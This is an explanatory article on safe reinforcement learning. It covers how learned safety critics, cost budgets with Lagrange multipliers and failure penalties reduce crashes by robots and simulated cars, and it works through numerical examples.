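# Safe reinforcement learning that changes the reward with a learned safety critic

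## Unsafe states and learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to discover which actions bring high rewards. That works well for a board game, where losing only wastes time, but badly for a car or a robot arm, because an untrained agent will try some actions that break things. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit such failures during and after training.

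One family of safe reinforcement learning methods changes the reward. Alongside the networks that learn the task, these methods train a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely failure is after a given action. During training, the algorithm uses this estimate to lower the reward of risky actions. The clearest example is Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning (SORL), which Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) introduced in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*.

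### States, actions and rewards

At every step the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation. For a robot this might be the angles and speeds of its joints. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is high when it makes progress on the task. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Many policies are partly random and assign a probability to each action. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. A car's position alone is not enough, because a car one metre from a wall may be parked or about to hit it.

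The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Penalties are discounted in the same way, so a distant crash counts less than an imminent one.

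Most algorithms estimate the action-value function Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course, explains the equation behind almost all such estimates, the Bellman equation. An action is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

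Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The equation lets an agent learn from one remembered transition at a time. The agent computes the right-hand side with its current estimates and moves the left-hand side a little towards the result. An update therefore first lowers the value of the last action before a crash, and later updates lower the values of the actions before that.

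An actor-critic agent has one network, the actor, that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates Q. Training adjusts the critic to better satisfy the Bellman equation and adjusts the actor to favour actions with high Q estimates. A plain actor-critic agent does not represent danger separately, so a crash affects learning only through the reward that follows it.

An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action it currently rates best, it would never discover a better one. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction*, the first chapter of the field's standard textbook, describes the conflict between exploring and using what the agent already knows as still unresolved. When outcomes involve chance, the agent must try each action many times to estimate its reward reliably. This makes exploration a safety problem, because the actions an agent has not yet tried include the harmful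 ones.

### Unsafe, irrecoverable and safe states

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of state using the example of a car driving towards a kerb. The designer has marked contact with the kerb as a failure, so contact is an unsafe state. At 80 km/h and one metre from the kerb, the car cannot brake in time. That state is irrecoverable, which means it is not yet a failure but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. At the same speed a kilometre away, many actions still avoid the kerb, so the state is safe, meaning neither unsafe nor irrecoverable. An action is safe if it leads to a safe state.

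A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, roughly what good tyres allow on a dry road, needs about 31 metres and 2.8 seconds to stop from 80 km/h. If steering cannot help, its state becomes irrecoverable about 31 metres from an obstacle, and the mistake that causes the crash is the failure to brake just before that point. When the car is one metre away, the crash is about a twentieth of a second off and the agent can do nothing to prevent it.

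The designer can list the unsafe states but usually not the irrecoverable ones. It is easy to specify that the car must not touch the kerb, but working out every combination of speed and distance from which contact is certain requires knowledge of the brakes, the tyres and the road. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) therefore ask the designer only for the unsafe states. They assume that once the agent enters an irrecoverable state, failure follows within a fixed number of steps, the failure horizon H*. For the car, H* is set by the time it takes to brake to a standstill, which is about 28 steps if the agent acts ten times a second.

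The environment signals failure only when the agent reaches an unsafe state, which can be up to H* steps after the action that caused it. A method that reacts only to unsafe states therefore reacts too late, and much of the later work in this field tries to give the warning by the last step at which the agent can still avoid failure.

### A safe policy and a safe training run

"Safe" can describe the policy that comes out of training or the training itself, and an algorithm can achieve one without the other. Suppose an agent crashes five hundred times in its first week of training and never again. Its final policy is safe, but it has had five hundred training violations, which are failures that occur while the agent is learning. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where a crash requires only a reset and some computing time, but a real robot would need five hundred repairs.

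Researchers disagree about whether an agent must be safe while it learns or only once training is over. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, state that they want a safe final policy and do not try to rule out violations during training. They consider that goal closer to classical control, which relies on a known model of the system or a carefully designed safety function. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require the agent to satisfy the safety constraint in every episode (one attempt at the task, from start to reset), though it may do the task poorly while it learns.

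The two goals also need separate measurements. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which introduces an algorithm called COX-Q, plots the safety cost of the episodes that gather training data separately from that of the policy under test. On a benchmark that limits how fast simulated robots may move, COX-Q's test cost fell well below the permitted level, while its training cost stayed close to that level. A low cost can also mean that an agent has not learned the task. On the humanoid robot, none of the competing algorithms learned to walk fast enough to reach the speed limit, so their costs were near zero in training and in testing.

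A common summary of training safety is the average cost over the whole run. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that this average hides differences between kinds of unsafe behaviour, and proposes a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row. This distinction matters for a robot that can stay in a forbidden zone for a while, but less when the first failure ends the episode. A fall ends the episode in the walking tasks that Thomas and colleagues use, so counting failures is enough there.

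### Why some failures come first

A model-free agent learns from the transitions it has experienced and has no model that predicts the next state. If it starts with no data, examples or description of what is dangerous, nothing in its experience before its first crash distinguishes the actions that lead to crashes from those that do not. Until then, its estimate of danger comes from the network's random starting weights. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* that violations are unavoidable when the safety signal is rare and unknown in advance, which is a common case.

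An agent that learns by trial and error cannot avoid all damage, but the total damage can be finite. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a very simple case, in which an agent faces a row of slot machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability. The agent drops a machine for good the first time it does damage. A machine with damage probability p takes 1/p pulls on average to expose, so three bad machines with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 would take about 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 pulls and do damage exactly three times. The agent never discards a harmless machine, but it can find the harmful ones only by pulling them, and the one that does damage least often takes by far the longest to find.

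Driving is harder because it has endlessly many possible states, although the similarity between neighbouring states makes learning easier. After a crash that began 20 metres out at 80 km/h, a neural network's danger estimate will probably also rise for 18 metres at 85 km/h, which the agent has never tried. This makes it plausible to use an estimate before it is finished. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) found that an agent can guarantee safety only once it has learned their measure, but that using the unfinished estimate during learning greatly reduced failures.

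Better algorithms alone cannot eliminate the first failures, because the agent lacks the information it would need to avoid them. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action brings unlimited reward, the other brings unlimited harm, and an agent can only guess which is which. Ordinary learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for instance because the environment resets after each episode. That is true of a simulator but not of a real road. As Liaw and Plaut point out, a car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more carefully afterwards.

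An agent that must avoid even the first failure therefore needs prior knowledge or help, such as the exact safety rule, a mentor to ask, or a fallback action that is always harmless. Wendl and colleagues start from a cautious policy, built from old data or a simulator, and hand control to it when the risk grows too large. Their guarantee holds with high probability throughout learning, but it depends on that starting policy being safe.

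An agent can also foresee danger by using a model of the environment. A model-based agent learns, or is given, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, so it can simulate actions without taking them. The car's agent can learn how speed responds to the brake on an empty road. If the designer has also marked the kerb as unsafe, the agent can then predict a crash without ever having crashed. Thomas and colleagues give this as their main reason for using a model. However, prediction errors compound because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction.

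### Putting a budget on cost

The usual way to state a safety requirement mathematically is the constrained MDP. It adds a cost to the MDP, for example 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and sets a budget d. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d. If a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, and costs are not discounted, then the expected total cost is the probability of failing, so d = 0.05 permits an average of one failure in twenty episodes.

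This kind of budget is better suited to limiting fuel use or wear than to preventing collisions. Zhang and colleagues prefer a limit that applies at every step for avoiding accidents. They report that when d is close to zero, agents often stop improving or exceed the budget.

Most algorithms handle the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the method. Write ν for the multiplier (many papers write λ, which in SORL stands for something else). At a fixed price, the agent solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward

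r − νc

where c is the cost of the step. After each round the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts the price, never letting it fall below zero:

ν ← ν + α(cost − d)

Most implementations use a small positive step size α. The penalty weight rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

An agent can take a shortcut with a 25% chance of a crash, or a longer route with a 1% chance and 3 points less reward. The shortcut adds 0.24 to the expected cost, so the agent prefers it as long as ν is below 3/0.24 = 12.5. The budget is 0.05, and α is set to 10 to keep the example short. ν starts at zero and rises by 2 per round while the agent takes the shortcut, so it reaches 14 after seven rounds. At a hundred episodes per round, that is about 175 crashes. The agent then switches to the long route, and ν falls by 0.4 per round. Four rounds later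 ν is 12.4, and the agent prefers the shortcut again. From then on, it takes the shortcut in one round out of six. Its average cost is then exactly 0.05, which meets the budget, but the crashes continue indefinitely.

These swings also occur in real training, though less regularly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute constraint violations during training to this kind of oscillation and overshoot. They damp it by making the Lagrange multiplier also respond to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is changing.

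The multiplier is still used. The standard layout in *SGPC* (2026) has one critic for reward and another for cost. The actor learns to maximise the reward estimate minus the multiplier ν times the cost estimate, and the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating ν.

### Where safety can act

Safe reinforcement learning methods can change either the reward the agent learns from or the action it takes. In the reward-based approach, the agent still carries out whatever action its policy picks, but it trains on a shaped reward, which is the environment's reward for the task (the task reward) after the safety signal has altered it. SORL works this way, and r − νc is a simple case. In the action-based approach, a shield, action filter or recovery policy blocks or replaces dangerous actions before they happen.

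Shaping the reward makes a car less likely to repeat a mistake, but it can't stop a car that is already heading for the kerb. A check on the car's actions can, if the check is right, but someone has to decide how much risk should trigger it. Honari and colleagues designed SORL partly to avoid tuning that threshold. According to Zhang and colleagues, methods that correct actions sometimes earn less reward, and methods that build safety into the training objective rarely reduce failures to zero, even when training has converged.

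## The safety critic, a learned estimate of future failure

SORL takes its safety critic from SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), an algorithm that Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to be Safe*. SQRL uses the critic mainly to reject risky actions.

### How the critic learns

Let c(s) be 1 if the state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The critic's score for taking action a in state s is

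Q_safe(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ_safe · E[V_safe(s′)]

V_safe(s′) is the average of Q_safe over the actions the policy might take in the next state, and γ_safe is a discount factor separate from the one for rewards. Q_safe is 1 in an unsafe state and, in any other state, the discounted average of V_safe(s′) over the possible next states. The factor (1 − c(s)) excludes anything after the first failure, which keeps Q_safe between 0 and 1.

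This is a Bellman equation with failures in place of rewards. The agent stores each transition in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience. For an update, the algorithm draws a transition from the buffer, samples an action a′ from the policy in the next state, and computes

target = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ_safe · Q̄_safe(s′, a′)

Q̄_safe is a lagging copy of the critic, used so that the target does not move with every update. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's score and the target.

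Suppose that in the stored transition the car rolls towards the kerb without touching it, and the lagging copy scores the next state and action at 0.60. With γ_safe = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. If the critic's current score is 0.30, a training step that closes a tenth of the gap raises it to 0.324. If the transition instead ends with the car touching the kerb, the next state scores 1 and the target is 0.9.

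The safety critic is trained with a Bellman target, which propagates the estimate of failure back to earlier actions. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled states would be simpler, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that it would only recognise failure at a single time step.

### What the discount hides

With γ_safe = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen scores 0.59 when it is 5 steps away, 0.12 at 20 steps and 0.005 at 50 steps. The score therefore mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it will come. A guaranteed failure in 20 steps gets the same score as a 13.5% chance of failure on the next step.

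This matters most for irrecoverable states. If the car starts braking from 80 km/h just too late, it touches the kerb about 28 steps later. The crash is already certain, but the score is only 0.05. With γ_safe = 0.99, the score would be 0.75.

In most of their experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues set γ_safe to 0.7 and rejected actions that scored above 0.1. With these settings, an action certain to lead to failure seven steps later scores 0.08 and is allowed. They tuned both numbers for each environment during pre-training, when failures were tolerable, because trying bad values on the real task would be dangerous.

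A larger γ_safe lets the critic account for failures further in the future, but the critic takes longer to learn. Each full round of updates is guaranteed only to reduce the critic's largest error to γ_safe times its previous value, so cutting that error to a tenth can take 22 rounds at 0.9 and about 230 at 0.99. A larger γ_safe also makes the score depend on everything the policy does over hundreds of steps, including mistakes it may soon stop making.

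At γ_safe = 1 the shrinking stops. A critic that scores every action 1 then satisfies the equation, because every target it computes is also 1, so more experience cannot correct it. At 0.9 the same critic would compute a target of 0.9 for every state that is not a failure, so its scores would start to fall. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a fixed discount but adds a compensation factor when estimating the probability of reaching a goal without failing.

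### Several quantities under one name

Researchers use "safety critic" for several different quantities. Two policies for the car illustrate the difference. The first is certain to crash in 20 steps. The second has a 1% chance of crashing on the next step and is safe otherwise.

| Quantity | Certain crash in 20 steps | 1% chance on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted chance of failure (γ_safe = 0.9) | 0.12 | 0.009 |
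| Undiscounted chance of failure | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the whole trajectory is safe | 0 | 0.99 |
| Expected total cost, if a crash costs 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Binary label (1 = the policy can fail) | 1 | 1 |

SQRL and SORL use the discounted chance of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines its safety limit by the undiscounted chance that an episode ends in failure, which is easier to interpret. For some critics, a high value means safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a critic that predicts the chance of staying safe over the next H steps. With H = 10, the car that will crash in 20 steps would get a perfect score.

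The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a cost critic as the expected discounted sum of future costs, which can exceed 1. This critic suits damage that varies in severity, but a high value may come from one serious collision or many light scrapes.

The binary label comes from Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*. They drop the discount, because a cut-off on a discounted score does not ensure that the agent can avoid failure for ever. Their critic learns the equation

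b(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · min b(s′, a′)

where the minimum runs over all the actions available in the next state. An action gets the label 1 if the state is already a failure, or if every action in the next state has the label 1. The ideal solution picks out exactly the unsafe and irrecoverable states, whatever the agent's current policy does.

Without a discount, a critic that labels everything unsafe also solves the equation. Castellano and colleagues proved that every other solution identifies a region in which the agent can stay forever without failing. To keep training from settling on the all-unsafe solution, they supply some state-action pairs known to be safe. The algorithm then relabels its stored transitions and retrains the network until the labels are consistent with one another.

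They tested this on a simulated pendulum that fails when it falls past the horizontal. The agent failed less often during training than one with a critic discounted at 0.9999, and afterwards almost all its episodes were safe. The discounted critic matched that only with its strictest cut-offs, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from. The pendulum has just two state variables, five possible actions and no randomness in how it moves, so the result is weak evidence about walking robots. The method also uses known safe examples, a form of prior knowledge that SQRL and SORL do not require.

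### The score depends on the policy

V_safe averages over the actions the current policy takes, so the SQRL and SORL critic estimates the risk of failure under that policy, even if the agent could act much more safely. At 80 km/h and 40 metres from the kerb, the car is in a safe state because it needs only 31 metres to stop. A policy that never brakes will hit the kerb in 18 steps, so under that policy the state scores 0.15. If the policy brakes in time half the time, the score is 0.075, and if it always does, the score is 0. Honari and colleagues therefore do not assume in their analysis that safe states have low scores.

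The critic's score for a given action therefore falls as the agent learns to behave well afterwards, but old experience can keep the score too high. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the policy is nearly random early in training, so even a cautious action is often followed by reckless ones. A critic trained on all of that experience may rate the cautious action as dangerous.

They therefore train the critic on a small buffer of recent episodes whose actions the critic has already screened. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, updating the critic this way made falls less frequent during pre-training and raised the reward on the later task. The one exception to the screening is the target, for which they sample a′ from the unscreened policy, because the untrained critic overestimates the risk of failure so much that it would reject most safe actions.

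### Too few failures and scores that are too low

A safety critic needs examples of failure to learn from, and these become rarer as the agent improves. If one stored transition in a thousand is a failure, a training batch of 256 will include a failure less than a quarter of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* warns that a critic trained on such data can forget kinds of failure it had learned to recognise. Its method keeps safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers so that training always includes some unsafe ones. SORL also copies its unsafe transitions into an extra buffer, and trains the critic on both the main buffer and the extra one.

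Replaying failures more often than they occur makes the critic overestimate risk when outcomes involve chance. If an action fails one time in ten and each failure counts twice, the critic trains on 2 failures in every 11 outcomes and learns a risk of 18% instead of 10%. This doesn't happen when the same action always has the same result.

Besides rare failures, another cause of low scores is that an agent looking for the action with the lowest predicted cost tends to find one whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.5, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The lower of the two estimates is 0.4 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.45. Bellman updates then pass this underestimate on to earlier states.

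Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for this bias in two established methods: constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, and a Lagrangian method with a damped multiplier. In both, the critic's predictions were consistently far below the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Underestimating cost makes dangerous regions look safe, so the agent explores them for the reward.

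Gao and colleagues address this by keeping a memory of unsafe states the agent has recently visited. The closer a new state is to those in memory, the more extra cost the algorithm adds to the critic's target. It adjusts this addition by comparing the critic's predictions with observed costs, so that the critic does not greatly overestimate cost instead. They report far fewer violations than existing methods, with similar reward.

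*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several critics and uses the highest cost that any of them predicts, so one low estimate is less likely to let a dangerous action through. This helps only where the critics disagree. If none of them was trained on data from a region, they may all be wrong in the same way there.

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) derives that if the critic's error never exceeds ε, tightening the cut-off between safe and unsafe by ε is enough to keep an optimistic error from admitting an unsafe action. However, ε is usually unknown for a neural network, and the paper's experiments use no such margin.

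### Conservative critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues build the caution into the training itself. They adapt conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets that deliberately underestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions. Reversing the sign of its extra term gives a critic that overestimates their danger. The critic minimises

α · (average Q_C over stored actions − average Q_C over the policy's actions) + ½ · (Bellman error)²

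where Q_C is the safety critic and α sets the strength of the caution. The first part raises the scores of actions the current policy would take and lowers the scores of actions already in the data. The second part pulls both back towards their Bellman targets.

For a critic that stores a separate number for each state and action, one such update has an exact solution:

Q_C = target + α · (π/μ − 1)

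Here π is the probability that the current policy takes the action, and μ is how often the action appears in the data for that state. If the policy takes an action twice as often as it appears in the data, the score rises by α. If the two frequencies match, the score stays the same. The scores that rise are therefore mainly those of actions the agent has recently started to take. An action the policy now takes less often than before gets too low a score, but the average over the policy's own choices is never too low.

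Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the critic both to limit the risk of each new policy and to screen individual actions. They prove that, with high probability, each new policy satisfies

chance of failure ≤ χ + sampling error − overestimate/(1 − γ) + allowance for the change in policy

where χ is the permitted chance of failure. A larger overestimate lowers the bound, which is the formal case for caution. The allowance is very large at realistic settings, however. With the values in their experiments, the overestimate would have to be about 28 to cancel it in the worst case, while the algorithm caps the critic's output at 1. The theorem explains why overestimating risk helps, but it does not certify the trained agents.

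The evidence for those agents comes from five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car crosses a maze with traps. In two more, a robot arm pushes a block that must not topple or leave a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot must walk without falling. Agents with the conservative critic had up to 50% fewer failures during training than agents using earlier safe exploration methods, and earned similar or better reward. Some of the other methods also reached a failure rate near zero, but much later in training. The results are averages over only four random seeds and reflect the combined effect of the critic and the action screening.

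Lowering χ reduced failures further and slowed learning. Even at χ = 0, the agents failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate, and failures took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limits. Raising α does not remove this problem. If the critic overestimates risk too much, no action passes the screening and the agent stops moving. The algorithm therefore stops screening after 100 attempts and takes the action with the lowest score, so the guarantee does not hold early in training.

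### The Uncertain Safety Critic

An overly cautious critic also does harm when the agent can still act. A critic that scores every action near 0.9 gives the agent almost no basis for choosing between them. If the critic wrongly marks a region as dangerous, the agent stays away and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car must reach a goal among twenty hazards. They mapped each critic's predicted cost across the arena and compared it with the true cost. A plain critic underestimated the cost at the edges of the hazards. The conservative critic raised its estimates nearly everywhere, which blurred the boundary between hazards and open ground.

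The Uncertain Safety Critic applies caution mainly where the critic's predictions are uncertain. For each sample in a training batch, it computes an uncertainty u, which is high when few other samples in the batch constrain the same network parameters. It then weights the caution by log(1 + u) and doubles that weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. For example, a sample with u = 0.1 and below-average predicted cost gets a weight of about 0.1, while one with u = 10 and above-average predicted cost gets about 4.8.

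This weight multiplies a term that compares the stored action's score with the scores of random alternatives. Bethell and colleagues say the term guards against underestimating cost. Minimising the printed formula would raise the stored action's score and lower those of the alternatives, which is the opposite of what the conservative critic does. Either the sign is a misprint, or the term makes the critic more cautious about actions the agent has already tried.

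A second step, refinement, is meant to reduce the uncertainty. The algorithm picks the most uncertain samples and gives each a new target, the average cost of its nearest well-predicted neighbours, with closer ones counting for more. If one neighbour has a cost of 0.2 and another, three times as far away, has a cost of 0.6, the new target is 0.3. Because these targets are guesses, a penalty keeps them from changing the critic's predictions abruptly.

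On the CarGoal2 map, the error in how predicted cost changes from place to place was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the Uncertain Safety Critic. The 83% reduction that Bethell and colleagues report compares the Uncertain Safety Critic with the plain critic. The conservative critic was still the best overall at separating hazardous from safe areas.

The next table gives the average reward and cost per episode during training, over five runs. The budget is the permitted cost. The first column of results is for the same learning algorithm without a safety critic.

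| Task (budget) | No critic: reward / cost | Plain critic: reward / cost | Conservative: reward / cost | Uncertain: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
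| FetchReach (5.0) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic's clearest gain is in reward. In the two CarButton tasks, where a car must press the right button among hazards, it earned more reward than either of the other critics at a cost close to that of the conservative critic, though the conservative critic's cost was lower in CarButton1. The Uncertain Safety Critic exceeded the budget in four of the six tasks. Bethell and colleagues cite a reduction in violations of about 40%, but this is relative to the agent with no critic.

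In ten test runs on CarButton2 after training, the agent with the plain critic was so timid that it never pressed the right button, and its cost was zero. The agent with the conservative critic succeeded in 80% of runs, and the agent with the Uncertain Safety Critic succeeded in all of them. The Uncertain Safety Critic's sharper cost map made the agent more capable but did not keep it within its limits. The agent's average cost was 13.6 in these runs, against a budget of 5, and 20.2 in CarGoal2.

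In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, the cost with refinement was 0.20 instead of 0.62, but the reward was also lower, at 3.76 instead of 6.64. The full method also took twice as long to train in both CarGoal tasks, 12 hours instead of 6 in one and 20 instead of 10 in the other.

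## Penalising failure itself, and how large the penalty must be

The simplest way to put safety into the reward is to give the agent a fixed negative reward, −C, when it reaches an unsafe state and the ordinary task reward everywhere else. This method needs no critic, and the designer only has to choose the size of the failure penalty C.

If C is too small, failing can be the best choice. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give an example in which the agent loses 1 point at every step until the task ends. It can either enter an unsafe state in one step, which ends the task, or reach the goal in two. If it loses only the usual 1 point for failing, it does best to fail at once, because reaching the goal would lose it 2. It prefers the goal only when it loses more than 2 points for failing.

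### Deriving the bound

Thomas and colleagues worked out a value of C that is large enough for any task with a given reward range, discount factor and failure horizon. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In their model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step.

Suppose the agent takes an action that leads to an irrecoverable state. At best it collects the highest task reward, r_max, for H* steps and then −C for ever. The discounted sum is

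best return after an unsafe action = [r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action the agent can avoid failure for ever, and at worst it collects the lowest task reward, r_min, at every step:

worst return after a safe action = r_min / (1 − γ)

An optimal agent never takes the unsafe action if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives

r_max − (r_max + C)γ^H* < r_min

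and solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

The gap between the best reward and the penalty must be larger than the range of task rewards divided by γ^H*. Dividing by γ^H* offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives H* steps late.

The next table gives the bound for task rewards between −1 and 1. The 28-step horizon corresponds to the car braking from 80 km/h.

| Discount factor γ | Failure horizon H* | C, if the agent pays at every step | Penalty, if the agent pays once |
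|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 1.21 | 121 |
| 0.99 | 28 | 1.65 | 165 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.46 | 446 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.74 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 37 | 372 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 75,000 | about 750,000 |

The last column matters because many training programs end the episode at the first failure, so the agent receives the penalty only once. A penalty of C at every step forever has a discounted total of C/(1 − γ), so a single penalty has to be 1/(1 − γ) times larger, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99. A designer who takes 1.21 from the formula and applies it once sets the penalty far too low, because an agent that expects −1 at every step would rather crash now for −1.21 than stay safe for a total of −100.

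The proof is off by one step because it omits the reward the agent collects for the unsafe action, before it enters the irrecoverable state. The exponent should therefore be H* + 1. For H* = 10, this raises the bound from 1.21 to 1.23, which hardly matters in practice.

The length of a time step matters more. If the car's agent acts a hundred times a second instead of ten, H* grows from 28 to 280 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the bound rises from 1.65 to 32. Raising γ to 0.999, so that the agent looks as many seconds ahead as before, brings the bound back to 1.65.

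The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it compares the most rewarding way to crash with the least rewarding way to stay safe, so a smaller penalty is often enough. Thomas and colleagues use the bound in SMBPO, an algorithm that also learns a model of the environment, and Honari and colleagues adopt it for SORL.

### Safe value functions

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved a more general result for deterministic systems. They apply the penalty once, at the failure, and also assume a failure horizon. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty threshold P* above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every safe state and gets as much task reward as any safe policy can.

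A larger penalty does not harm the optimal policy, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty. Raising it lowers only the returns of policies that fail.

If the task rewards have the same range everywhere, their threshold is

P* = [r_max(1 − γ^(H*+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_max − r_min)/γ − V_low] / γ^H*

V_low is the return of the best safe policy from the least favourable safe state. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the lowest possible V_low is −100, and P* is about 124. The table gives 121 because the two papers count the steps around the failure differently. If the agent can earn a return of at least 0 from every safe state, P* falls to about 14. The required penalty therefore depends heavily on how low the return from staying safe can be.

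Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, which is five seconds from the edge. If it drives off the edge, it gains 1 point per second while it falls, then breaks on landing. With a discount that shrinks rewards by a factor of about 2.7 every second, the penalty for breaking must be above 4.4 if the fall lasts one second and above 39 if it lasts three. A longer fall requires a larger penalty because the robot collects more reward before the crash and the discount shrinks the later penalty more.

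As the robot becomes more far-sighted, the penalty it needs falls and then rises slightly. If the discount shrinks rewards that much every fifth of a second, the threshold for the one-second fall is 59. At the middle setting it is 4.4. With almost no discounting it is 6, because the robot now counts the full 5 points it loses by crossing the shelf as well as the 1 point it gains by falling.

The threshold also depends on the design of the task reward. In another example, a simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the reward is 1 at the desired orbit and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough. If the reward is 1 whenever the satellite is near the right distance, whatever its speed, the threshold is 111, because a satellite that is already certain to drift away can still earn reward. A reward that punishes high speed and fuel use makes some safe states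 unattractive, and the threshold is then 136.

### When chance plays a part

Massiani and colleagues restrict their theorem to deterministic systems. They expect it to extend to systems with random disturbances if the agent can stay within a set of states where no disturbance can force it to fail. A sufficiently icy road may have no such set, because every policy has some chance of crashing. The designer then has to allow some risk, and the authors expect a failure penalty to make the resulting policy worse at its task.

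They illustrate the difficulty using an agent that can either stay put and earn nothing or take a rewarded action that ends in failure. The designer's risk limit allows the failing action one time in ten. The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions earns the same return, so the reward doesn't favour the one that fails at the permitted rate. The Lagrange multiplier in the earlier shortcut example has the same problem at ν = 12.5, where the two routes are equally good.

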